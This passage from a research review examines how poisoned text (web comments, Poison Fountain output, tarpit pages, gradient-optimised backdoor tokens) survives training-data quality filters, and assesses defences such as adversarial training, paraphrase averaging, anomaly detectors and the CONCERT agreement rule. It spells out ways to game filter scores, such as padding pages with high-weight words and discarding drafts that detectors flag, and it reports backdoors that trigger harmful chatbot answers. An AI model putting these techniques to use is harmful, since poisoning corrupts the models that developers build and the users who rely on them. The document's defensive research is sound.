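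IBM's choice of examples could even help an attacker. If a language model wrote most of the good examples, the filter may favor that style, which an attacker can reproduce by asking a language model to write the poison. This is a guess based on the training data, not a measurement.

Both classifiers use fastText, a method cheap enough to run on trillions of words. It turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and computes the score from the average. With two classes, this amounts to learning one weight per word and averaging the weights:

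s = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Word order hardly affects the score, except within the short phrases that some versions of the filter count as units. "Canberra, not Sydney, is the capital of Australia" uses the same words as "Sydney, not Canberra, is the capital of Australia", so the two sentences get nearly the same score.

Averaging also helps anyone who adds a little text to someone else's page. Suppose an article has 960 words with an average weight of 1.0, and an attacker posts a 40-word comment with an average weight of −4.0. The comment alone would score 0.02. On the page, it lowers the average from 1.0 to 0.8 and the score from 0.73 to 0.69. The comment affects whether the page is kept only if the threshold lies between those two scores.

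Other filters use small transformers, which process words in context and so can score a coherent sentence differently from the same words shuffled. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular open corpus, is trained to rate a page's educational value. Such a model learns to reproduce the ratings it was trained on rather than to check facts, though it might give a low score to a page with a glaring error if low-rated training pages often contained similar errors.

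According to Emami Gohari and colleagues, datasets such as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu discard around 90% of their data. A low survival rate for poison is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the survival rate of ordinary text.

### A comment on someone else's page

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a web page would reach the training data if a developer used the filters of Dolma 3. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

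P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most open pretraining data, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real sites. In saved copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words. The program that extracts the main text of a page kept 71.9% of these comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed all the filters:

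0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which does not match these figures. The table breaks down the 5.5%. Each percentage is a share of the pages that reached that stage.

| Stage | What it checks | Pages that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| Language filter | Whether the page is in English | 40.4% |
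| Learned quality filter | Resemblance to good examples, with a threshold for each topic | 47.1% |

The learned filter had the highest pass rate of the three filters. The poison probably had little to do with the loss at the language stage, because most of the web isn't in English. If an attacker commented only on English pages and the other two pass rates stayed the same, 13.6% of the pages would pass all three filters instead of 5.5%.

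An attacker also wouldn't spend time on pages that don't take comments. The estimate implies that about 4% (0.719 × 0.055) of posted comments would reach the corpus. In experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents, and getting that many comments into the corpus would take about 6,300 posts. But the documents in their largest model's training data averaged nearly 1,700 tokens, so 250 short comments might have much less effect.

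Other parts of the estimate favor the attacker. HalfLife assumes that every page with comments accepts new ones. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% had a form that accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.03%. Spam protection and moderators would reduce it further, and a crawler would have to visit the page after the comment appeared. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that hidden bot protection could make their figure too high, and that other developers' filters might give different results.

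They compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison makes the threat easy to picture, but it assumes that every page that accepts comments has a poisoned one, and it counts the whole page as poisoned even if the attacker wrote only 37 of its words. It also compares a share of crawled pages with a share of a finished corpus.

### Did the filters notice the poison?

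The filters passed 7.2% of pages that kept their original comments and 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments. Graf and colleagues describe the difference as not significant. Even if the difference is real, the filters would give only weak protection, since poisoned pages passed about three-quarters as often as unpoisoned ones.

In one published example, a quality filter kept a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia and that this explains why people there do "crazy stunts". The page scored only 0.003, but the keep threshold for its topic was about 0.00001, so its score was nearly 300 times as high as it needed to be. A filter with such a low threshold can reject only the pages it rates worst, and one silly comment won't put an ordinary page among them.

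Whether such comments would change a finished model is less certain. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with claims that favored an attacker's company over a rival. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. When the claims made up 0.001% of the training tokens, this rate rose from 52.5% to 63.7% for the largest model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the poisoned model's rate was only 2.3 percentage points above the clean model's.

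Those claims had labels marking a user's question and an assistant's answer, which a developer could easily filter out. Claims without labels look more like real comments, and they had a similar effect before instruction tuning. After tuning, they affected the largest model less than any other format did, with no effect (−0.3 points) even when they made up 0.1% of its training tokens. These experiments put the claims directly into the training data, so they don't show how much a real commenting campaign would change.

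### Why advertisements didn't get through

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements, which an attacker could buy to place text on other people's pages, almost never reach the quality filter. They examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves a page before the browser code that fetches the advertisement has run.

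They also loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser and waited for the advertisements to appear. This time, 76% of the slots held a separate embedded page whose contents the text extractor couldn't reach. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but that text was automatic topic links from Google and stray code. The route failed because of how websites display advertising, so the test doesn't show whether the filter would reject an advertiser's claims. The test also excluded sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own page.

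### A live service that generates plausible errors

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured text that people already serve to crawlers in protest against AI. They are a different team from the one that made the 2024 prediction and from the developers of LESSER. They studied Poison Fountain, a service to which website owners can redirect suspected AI crawlers. It generates new text or code containing deliberate errors for every request.

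The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. They counted a response as defective if it contained a false claim, broken logic, or a misused or nonexistent software function. They found defects in 69.6% of the text and 66.5% of the code. One sports report described a game by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. One program had two branches swapped, so it wrote an empty value whenever there was a real one to save.

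When the team ran the DCLM classifier on its own, it scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its keep threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. If a developer used only this classifier and poison made up a small part of the pool, selection would nearly quadruple the poison's share.

The classifier's training may explain this result, since most Poison Fountain text reads like technical documentation, which is closer to answers and explanations than a typical web page is. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave the poison a slightly higher average score than ordinary text from the FineWeb corpus, 1.21 against 1.14. That difference is weak evidence of how much poison would pass, which depends on the highest scores.

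Results differ for complete pipelines, because rules and other checks run before a learned filter or replace it. The table compares survival rates for three kinds of text. FineWeb and C4 use only rules to judge quality. The DCLM figure for real English pages is approximate because only a few survived.

| Filter | Poison Fountain text | Real English pages | Real technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
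| C4 pipeline | 50.8% | 46.8% | 55.3% |
| FineWeb pipeline | 13.0% | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 0.1% | Under 1% | 0.2% |

DCLM kept only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text, but its learned classifier removed little of it. A single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals. Technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols, so the rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. C4 doesn't use that rule and kept about half of both the Poison Fountain text and the genuine documentation.

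An attacker could avoid the rule by writing ordinary prose. The FineWeb results offer some evidence for this. Only 1.6% of the documentation-style poison survived, compared with 13.0% of all the Poison Fountain text, so the news stories and other pieces must have survived far more often. The 42.6% figure for DCLM's classifier covers all the text together, so it is unclear how many of these pieces that classifier would accept.

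A perplexity filter wouldn't have helped either. The poison had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb text, so the text with deliberate errors was easier to predict than real web text.

### The code result comes from rules

Another public pipeline, StarCoder2, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the samples the team checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering, as were 65.2% of those that passed.

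StarCoder2 has no learned quality filter. Its rules remove files such as near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines. Nearly all the poisoned code was syntactically valid, so it didn't trigger the rules. The result shows that such rules do little to stop code that runs incorrectly, but it isn't evidence about learned classifiers.

The attack also depends on the poisoned code getting into the pool. StarCoder2 draws on code repositories, not web pages, so someone would have to upload the files to a repository first. Another tool automates the upload, but the researchers didn't upload anything or train a model on the code.

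### Poison with a known effect

Poison Fountain has never been shown to damage a model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested records from three published attacks that do damage models. One set planted a backdoor in a film-review classifier, one made a code-completion model suggest insecure code, and one made a chatbot answer harmful requests after a trigger word. The researchers ran each poisoned record and its clean original through the same filters.

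The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. In some tests the poisoned version passed more often, because the payload made a short document longer or replaced a brief refusal with a fluent answer. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the harmful answers an average score of 0.93 and the refusals 0.95.

These tests partly support the 2024 prediction that fluent poison would get past most filters. Fluent poison tends to do about as well as the clean text it resembles, and in the test of Poison Fountain on the DCLM classifier it did much better than the average page. But the prediction was too simple, because a strict pipeline can discard nearly everything, poisoned or not. An attacker who needs a fixed number of documents in the corpus can make up for those losses by posting more.

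### Tarpits and the missing full stop

Some website owners use tarpits, programs that waste a crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes, one of the best known, generates text with a Markov chain, which chooses each word based on what tends to follow the preceding words in a sample text. This text reads well for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole.

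Zhang and colleagues found that 2.0% of Nepenthes pages survived the DCLM pipeline, and that the learned classifier removed most of the rest. But the classifier passed ordinary English pages at about the same low rate, so this result doesn't show that it can distinguish nonsense from real writing.

The classifier did even worse on Iocaine, a tarpit whose pages contain only titles, links and strings of words. On its own, the classifier scored 89.7% of this output above the keep threshold. In the full pipeline, the language filter removed most of the pages and a set of rules removed the rest. A learned score can be badly wrong on text unlike its training examples, and developers who skip the simpler checks would be relying on it to filter such text.

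Whether a tarpit page survives can also depend on punctuation. The FineWeb pipeline kept 69.1% of the archived pages from one blogger's tarpit. To find out why, researchers rebuilt the tarpit's page format, filled it with Markov text based on 19th-century scientific prose, and changed one property at a time. The pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop, but 16.4% without those full stops.

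FineWeb's hand-written quality rules caused that difference, though the study doesn't identify the particular rule. The same change raised the survival rate under C4, which also uses rules, from 7.4% to 49.2%. It made no difference under DCLM, whose learned classifier rejected the punctuated pages. The learned filter was the better defence in this case, although 4.4% of pages in a version with shorter paragraphs passed it. The result might differ for Markov text that imitates modern writing.

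Tarpit text has also reached a real corpus. Two of the monthly crawls used in the published FineWeb dataset had captured 36 pages from a public Nepenthes maze. The researchers searched FineWeb's data from those crawls and found one of the 36 pages. That matches their reconstruction of the pipeline, which kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, or about one in 36. They found no such case for Poison Fountain, which started after the dataset's last crawl.

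### Poison that a classifier caught every time

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a learned filter working. The paper describes a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained a model on their text. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens. The owner then adds poisoned text that teaches the model the response, even though neither string appears in the dataset.

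An automated search adjusts the poison's tokens until their gradients would move the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the test needed less than 0.005% of the training tokens to be poison. The chance that a model trained without the poison would match the secret responses as closely was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

The search did not require readable text, and one published sample contains the words "fulfil to a better the way to the authoritative East vs Adam". A small transformer that NVIDIA released for rating text quality classified every poisoned sample as low quality, so filtering the whole dataset with it would have removed them all.

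Bouaziz and colleagues do not report how much ordinary web text the same classifier would have removed. They also say a perplexity filter would catch the poison, but the average perplexity they give for it is 8.6, which is typical of ordinary English for a model of the size they used. That figure may be the logarithm of the perplexity, in which case the filter would work as they say.

The filters mostly ignored Poison Fountain's errors, which are in the meaning of fluent text. The *Winter Soldier* poison, by contrast, works through unusual combinations of tokens, which also make it look like junk. A learned filter can force an attacker to give up that kind of poison or disguise it.

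### Writing text to beat the filter

Poison Fountain text passed the DCLM classifier because it was fluent and had a style the classifier scored highly. Zhang and colleagues didn't revise any of it in response to filter scores. An attacker can also optimise against a filter by scoring a draft, changing it and keeping the changes that raise its score. The evidence on whether this adds much is mixed, and the results depend on how much of the document the attacker controls.

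Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write comments containing false facts, false accusations against public figures, or false statements about which company had made a model. After each round, they ran the pages through the public filters and told GPT-4.1 which comments had survived. Further rounds did not significantly increase survival. One possible reason is that fastText averages over all the words on a page, so rewriting 40 words barely changes the average for a long page. Most of the pages also failed for reasons that no comment could fix, such as being in the wrong language.

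The commenter would do better to run the public filters first and pick pages that already pass by a wide margin. Graf and colleagues do not determine how much an attacker could gain from this kind of information.

Someone who writes the whole page could also raise its fastText score by adding harmless text with high weights, because the score depends on the average weight of the page's words. Suppose a poisoned page of 500 words has an average weight of −1.0, which gives a score of 0.27. If the author adds 500 words with an average weight of 3.0, the page's average rises to 1.0 and its score to 0.73. The payload remains intact, as it did in the Python script whose similarity score improved with extra advice about routers. Neither Graf and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried this on complete pages.

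The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning data. Li, Chen and colleagues attacked DataMan by rewriting harmful records. Strict filtering removed all the originals but let nearly all the rewritten versions through. This result might not carry over to web filters, because DataMan is a language model rather than a fastText classifier and the records were much shorter than most web pages.

An attacker may not need to optimise a false claim to get it past the filter if the claim is written in good English. This makes the failure harder to fix than if only specially tuned text got through. A developer could train the filter on examples of tuned text, and it might learn to recognise their quirks, but a false claim about Australia's capital has no stylistic quirks to recognise.

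## Can a single score be made robust?

A robust selection score would hardly change when a supplier rewords a record without making it more useful for training. A larger scoring model doesn't guarantee this, since larger models kept more false facts when Ren and colleagues used them to select data by IFD. A developer could instead limit the score to reliable features, train the scoring model on manipulated text, average the score over several paraphrases, or screen out manipulated records before scoring. The evidence for all four comes from related tasks, and nobody seems to have published a test of any of them in a selector that a supplier is trying to game.

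### Do the same features come back after retraining?

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. A feature that disappears when the developer retrains the SAE may be partly an accident of training, and a selector that uses it could rank the same records differently after each retraining.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations, changing only the random start. They compared features by their decoder directions, which the SAE uses to rebuild activations. A feature counted as recurring in another SAE if its cosine similarity to some feature there was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

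The table gives some of their results for SAEs with 16,384 features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own learned threshold.

| SAE type | Features active per token | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
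| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 0.862 |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 0.902 |

The ReLU SAE had the most stable features but rebuilt the activations least accurately. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improved accuracy but reduced stability. With more training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

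Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much sharper drop on a smaller model, Pythia-70m. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most features had almost stopped responding to anything, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. Lim and colleagues used an easier test than Gerasimov and colleagues, requiring a match in just two other SAEs. A feature that recurs in 80% of runs would pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but Gerasimov and colleagues would not count that feature as stable.

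The amount of training data also affects whether an SAE's features recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2.2% of features matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 28.9% after 50 million. The 50-million-token SAE already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full one, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that the features would recur.

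Ghosh and colleagues required a feature's encoder direction to match as well as its decoder direction. This stricter test is more relevant to data selection because MoNA and similar selectors use only the encoder. But a developer can still learn something from matching decoders about when a feature responds. When Lim and colleagues checked their stable features on new text, matched pairs mostly responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

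Lim and colleagues predicted features' stability from six statistics of a single SAE, such as how often and how strongly a feature is active, so a developer wouldn't have to train 96 SAEs to find the stable ones. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time (an AUROC of 0.87), compared with 61% using frequency alone and 50% by guessing. The best single predictor was crowding, meaning how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

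Another option is to build an SAE from stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. A very small SAE can also be stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across five runs of an SAE with only 15 features. However, a selector would need far more than 15 features to tell a router guide from a recipe.

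### Would stable features be harder to manipulate?

A score limited to stable features might be harder to game, but this is an inference, because none of these studies tried to manipulate the features or used them to select data.

The best argument for removing unstable features is that many of them respond to superficial details. In the automatic descriptions that Gerasimov and colleagues collected, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. A supplier could probably activate such a feature by adding an odd fragment of text. Unstable features are also rarer, so a coverage score that rewards rare features would give the supplier extra credit for the fragment. Removing unstable features would prevent this trick. It would probably help MoNA less, since MoNA already gives little weight to rarely active features.

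Work on images offers some support. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) describes a method that chooses which features a classifier should use while training it on slightly altered examples. The method made the classifier more robust and the chosen features more consistent between runs. But it trained for robustness directly, so the result doesn't show that choosing consistent features would be enough to make a classifier robust.

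Stability wouldn't stop a supplier from activating features that represent real subjects. For example, the invented Wi-Fi record activated a cooking feature by mentioning a secret recipe, and that feature would probably recur in every SAE.

Crowding could also make stable features easier to manipulate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that models became more vulnerable as more features shared the same number of dimensions. When features' directions overlap, small changes to many of them can add up to a large change in one. Stable features tend to have close neighbours, so a supplier may be able to change them this way.

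A stable feature is also easier for an outsider to copy. Even if the developer keeps its SAE private, a supplier can train another one on the same public language model. Features that recur in nearly every SAE will probably be in the supplier's replica, while many of the unstable ones will not. Limiting the score to stable features would then let the supplier estimate the score more accurately.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could repeat Li and colleagues' one-token attack separately on stable and unstable features, matching the two groups for how often and how strongly they are active. They would then need to repeat it on whole records in a working selector, since averaging over hundreds of tokens may matter more than stability.

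### Training the encoder on manipulated text

In adversarial training, developers search for changes to an input that fool a model, then train the model to give the right output despite them. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the text half of CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. The aim was for a caption with a typo to have nearly the same embedding as the original.

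Their method, LEAF, keeps the original encoder as a reference and trains a copy. For each caption S, it looks for an altered caption S′ that moves the copy's output as far as possible from the reference, then adjusts the copy to reduce the distance:

minimise the largest value of ‖reference(S) − copy(S′)‖²

The altered caption can differ from the original by only one character. Trying every possible change would be slow, so LEAF picks 50 random positions, tries a space in each, and keeps the position where the space has the largest effect. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one with the largest effect. The search took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an earlier method that gave similar robustness.

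The team tested the encoder by classifying news articles while an attacker changed one character in each. Accuracy rose from 44.5% with the original encoder to 63.3%. Training on random typos, without searching for the worst one, gave about half of this improvement. The new encoder also did better than the original when the attacker changed up to five characters. The team tested it on classification, image search and image generation, but not on data selection.

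Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed only single-character changes because replacing a word often changes what a sentence means, and then the encoder should give a different output. They cite a study in which 56.5% of word-level attacks changed the meaning. Changing one character can also turn one English word into another, so they excluded changes that did this. Without this rule, training still made the encoder more robust to typos but reduced its accuracy on images from 74.7% to 65.5%.

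A paid supplier has little need for typos, since it can write the whole record. LEAF also trains the copy to match the original encoder's output on unaltered text, so a scoring model trained this way would give a well-written answer with a security hole the same score as the original model did.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) seems to be the closest published work to a robust quality score. It covers search engines' ranking models and reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its attacks include swapping words and inserting extra content. Swaps guided by a language model produced much more readable text than swaps guided by gradients, and still changed the scores. None of these models is a filter for training data, though a reward model does a similar job to DEITA's quality model.

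To train a quality filter adversarially, a developer would need pairs of texts that deserve the same score, and could make some by changing a document's style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a document in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score on a classifier meant to measure educational value. A developer could train the classifier to give both versions the same score, which would remove one way to inflate it. But some rewrites make a text clearer or more complete, and the filter should reward those. A supplier could improve a poisoned record in the same ways, and the record would then deserve a higher score by the filter's own standard.

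Ordinary training choices can also change what a filter favours. *Gaperon* (2025) tested how filters rank text that resembles benchmark questions. The DCLM classifier ranked it so highly that keeping the top 5% of documents would multiply its share by about 20, the maximum possible at that cutoff. The Gaperon team's own classifier showed no strong preference for it. Neither classifier had adversarial training, so a developer could remove some biases just by choosing different training examples, but would have to notice them first.

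### Averaging over paraphrases

A developer could also have a language model paraphrase each record several times and average the paraphrases' scores. The supplier doesn't know which words the paraphrases will contain, so it can't rely on any particular word.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, which uses a similar idea to protect chatbots. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the responses. This works because the strange strings that attackers add to prompts often fail after small changes.

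In this invented example, the selector grades records from 0 to 10 and keeps those that score at least 7.

| Record | Original score | Scores of five paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer with one odd word that raises its score | 9 | 4, 4, 9, 4, 4 | 5.0 |
| Insecure script surrounded by advice about routers | 8 | 8, 7, 8, 8, 7 | 7.6 |
| Honest guide to resetting a router | 8 | 7, 8, 8, 7, 8 | 7.6 |

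Averaging the score over several paraphrases drops the weak answer below the cutoff, because the odd word survives in only one of them. The insecure script still passes because its high score comes from the advice, which every paraphrase keeps, so averaging can't separate it from the honest guide.

The attack by Ren and colleagues lies between these cases, because the best-scoring draft may owe its score to lucky wording or to better content. Suppose the typical draft scores 6, and differences in wording alone give the scores a standard deviation of 1. The best of eight independent drafts would then score about 7.4 on average and usually pass. Paraphrasing it would change the wording, so the paraphrases' average score would fall back towards 6. If the best draft instead scored highest because it explained the code more fully, its paraphrases would score well too.

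Nobody has measured how much of the gain from choosing among drafts comes from wording. A developer could find out by paraphrasing the winning drafts and scoring them again. Averaging should also help with non-adversarial data, because it would smooth out the changes in SAE features that ordinary rewording causes.

In the clearest test of scoring paraphrases instead of the original text, a detector of AI-written text performed worse. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) replaced each of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents with five paraphrases, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. When an attacker had already paraphrased the machine-written documents to evade detection, it fell from 0.96 to 0.77. The paraphrases had the style of the model that wrote them, which hid the differences the detector relied on.

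A quality or relevance score should lose less from averaging over paraphrases, because they keep most of a text's content. But style affects many quality scores, as the Wikipedia result shows, so a paraphraser that writes polished prose could raise the scores of bad records and make them harder to distinguish from good ones. Before considering attacks, a developer would need to check that averaging doesn't make selection worse on honest data.

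Cost also limits the method. Generating five paraphrases of each record in a pool of 10,000 produces 50,000 texts, which is feasible for fine-tuning but would be far too expensive for a web filter that processes trillions of words.

### Looking for signs of manipulation

A developer can keep the score unchanged and try to remove manipulated records before scoring. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for texts in which an attacker has replaced words to fool a classifier. The detector uses ELECTRA, a public language model trained to spot words that another model has substituted into a sentence.

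RTD-Guard masks the five tokens that look most like replacements and compares the classifier's confidence before and after. The confidence should change sharply if the text was manipulated, because the attack depends on the masked words, and should change little otherwise. RTD-Guard flags the text if the confidence changes by more than 0.3 (a squared change above 0.09).

In one example, an attacker changed "fraud squad chief" in a news item to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. After masking, the classifier returned to science and technology with a confidence of 0.96, leaving at most 0.04 for world news. Confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, and the squared change of at least 0.25 was well above the threshold.

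Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard against four word-replacement attacks on three datasets of news and reviews. When they allowed it to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts, it caught 96% to 100% of the altered ones. A detector based on perplexity caught 14% to 70%.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be acceptable for many selectors. In a pool of 9,900 honest records and 100 altered ones, the developer would discard 990 honest records and still have plenty to fill a 15% budget. To use the method on a selection score, the developer could mask the suspicious tokens and check whether the score drops. This might catch the strange replacements that moved SAE features in the one-token attacks, but Zhu and colleagues tested only classifiers.

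They also left out attacks that rewrite whole sentences, arguing that these succeed less often and change the meaning too much. That argument is reasonable when an attacker has to disguise an existing text, but a data supplier has no original to preserve and can have a language model write the record from scratch.

### Why fluent poison leaves little to find

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested detectors on poison much closer to what a supplier might submit. In their scenario, a developer collects fine-tuning records from the public, and one contributor wants the finished model to reveal other people's questions. The contributor submits two kinds of records. The first kind contains ordinary mathematics questions with answers. In the second kind, the prompt asks for a question on some topic and the response gives one, which teaches the model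 to repeat questions from its training data.

The attack worked on every model tested. With 100 poisoned records among 5,140, the attacker could recover 8.4% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B, up from 2.4% without the poisoned records.

The researchers then tried to find the poison with three anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest of the dataset. They ran each detector on the instructions, the responses and the two together, flagging the most unusual 2% of texts after removing duplicates. They also asked a language model to judge each record's relevance, safety and respect for privacy.

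The best result came from running the CVDD detector on responses alone. Of the records it flagged, 36.9% were poisoned, and it found 38.8% of all poisoned records, for an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found no poisoned records. The language-model judge had an F1 score of 0.024, hardly better than the score of about 0.02 expected from flagging 2% of the records at random.

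This test screened fine-tuning data, so it is closer to data selection than the other evidence here. But no selector ranked the records, and the attacker didn't write them to get past the detectors. Furukawa and Oprea attribute the failure to how ordinary the poisoned records look. They are on topic and well written, with no harmful content. CVDD may have done better on responses because some poisoned responses are questions rather than the solutions a developer would expect.

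Word-replacement attacks are easier to detect than records written entirely by a language model, because the new word doesn't fit the sentence around it. A language model chooses each word to fit the words before it, so it leaves no such mismatch. Its text can even be more predictable than human writing, as the Poison Fountain text was.

The supplier's search for a high score may make the record look even more normal. Ren and colleagues' attacker gives the language model examples of highly ranked records to imitate, so the poisoned records resemble those the developer most wants. The remaining difference is the payload, such as a false date or a skipped certificate check. A detector of unusual text is unlikely to flag either, because legitimate records contain many dates and honest programmers sometimes skip the check too.

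A supplier can also run freely available detectors, such as ELECTRA, on its own drafts. If a detector flags a draft, the supplier only has to discard it and generate another.

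## Does requiring agreement between several selectors hold up?

When Ren and colleagues required two selectors to agree, this kept out all the insecure code and most of the false facts. But in both tests, the second selector alone already ranked that kind of poison low. The defence depends on at least one selector penalising the payload, which a developer can't easily check without knowing what the payload is.

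### How CONCERT combines two rankings

The defence, CONCERT, includes an audit of suppliers, but its selection rule requires only scores. The rule pairs the developer's existing selector, which a supplier may have learned to game, with a second one.

Scores from different selectors aren't directly comparable. IFD is a ratio, for instance, while AlpaGasus gives grades from 0 to 5. CONCERT therefore converts each score to a percentile rank, with 0% for the best record in the pool and 100% for the worst. It then computes the correlation between the first selector's ranks and those of each candidate partner, and chooses the candidate with the lowest correlation. Each record gets the worse of its two ranks:

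worse rank = max(rank in the first selector, rank in the partner)

CONCERT keeps the k records where this number is lowest. The invented example below shows four records from a large pool, and the budget has room for two of them.

| Record | First selector | Partner | Worse rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python script with a security hole | 1% | 70% | 70% | 35.5% |
| Guide to resetting a router | 10% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
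| Answer about changing a Wi-Fi password | 30% | 45% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Poem about soup for a cold | 75% | 5% | 75% | 40% |

The first selector alone would keep the script and the router guide. The worse-rank rule replaces the script with the Wi-Fi answer. Averaging the ranks would select the script again, because its excellent rank in one selector offsets its poor rank in the other.

Ren and colleagues compared the two rules on their insecure code. DEITA alone kept 223 records, including all 93 poisoned ones. With IFD added, averaging the ranks kept 7 poisoned records and the worse-rank rule kept none. Even 7 is about half of what a random draw would keep, so most of the benefit came from adding IFD, and the choice of rule mattered less.

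The worse-rank rule can fail to separate records when a selector's grades are coarse. Records with equal scores share the average of their ranks, so if the partner gave half the pool its top grade, each of those records would have a rank of 25%. For any of them that the first selector placed in its top 25%, the worse of the two ranks would be exactly 25%. CONCERT would have to break these ties by an arbitrary record key, even between the first selector's top-ranked record and one it ranked near 25%.

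### What the proof guarantees

Ren and colleagues prove that CONCERT keeps only records that rank at or above a common cutoff in both selectors. The cutoff is the worst rank that any kept record has in either selector, which is 45% in the example. CONCERT excludes any record that ranks below the cutoff in one selector, however well it ranks in the other.

The proof doesn't limit how much poison CONCERT keeps or how much harm that poison does. If both selectors rank all the poison above the cutoff, CONCERT can keep all of it. The cutoff also depends on the pool and can be much looser than the budget. When two rankings are unrelated, a fraction t² of the pool is in the top t of both. To fill a 15% budget, t² must equal 0.15, so t is about 0.39. A supplier then has to get a record into the top 39% of two rankings instead of the top 15% of one.

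The cutoff would be 15% if the two rankings were identical and 57.5% if they were exact opposites, so choosing the least correlated partner tends to loosen it. Adding a third unrelated selector would loosen it to about 53%.

By the same arithmetic, even a partner that ranks records at random would give some protection. If the first selector puts all the poison at the top of its ranking, about 39% of the poison would pass both selectors, and the enrichment factor would fall from a maximum of 6.67 to about 2.6. A reduction of that size therefore shows only that the second ranking differs from the first.

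Adding a selector that neither favors nor penalizes a payload would do no better. IFD strongly concentrated refusals, while DEITA was close to neutral on them. If refusals are spread evenly through DEITA's ranking, requiring IFD and DEITA to agree could still leave refusals concentrated by a factor of more than 2. CONCERT has not been tested on refusals.

### Results on false facts and insecure code

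DEITA was the first selector in both tests. In the table, "clean data kept" is the share of DEITA's high-value clean records that remained in the selection.

| | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate partners | IFD, AlpaGasus, LESS | IFD |
| Partner chosen | AlpaGasus | IFD |
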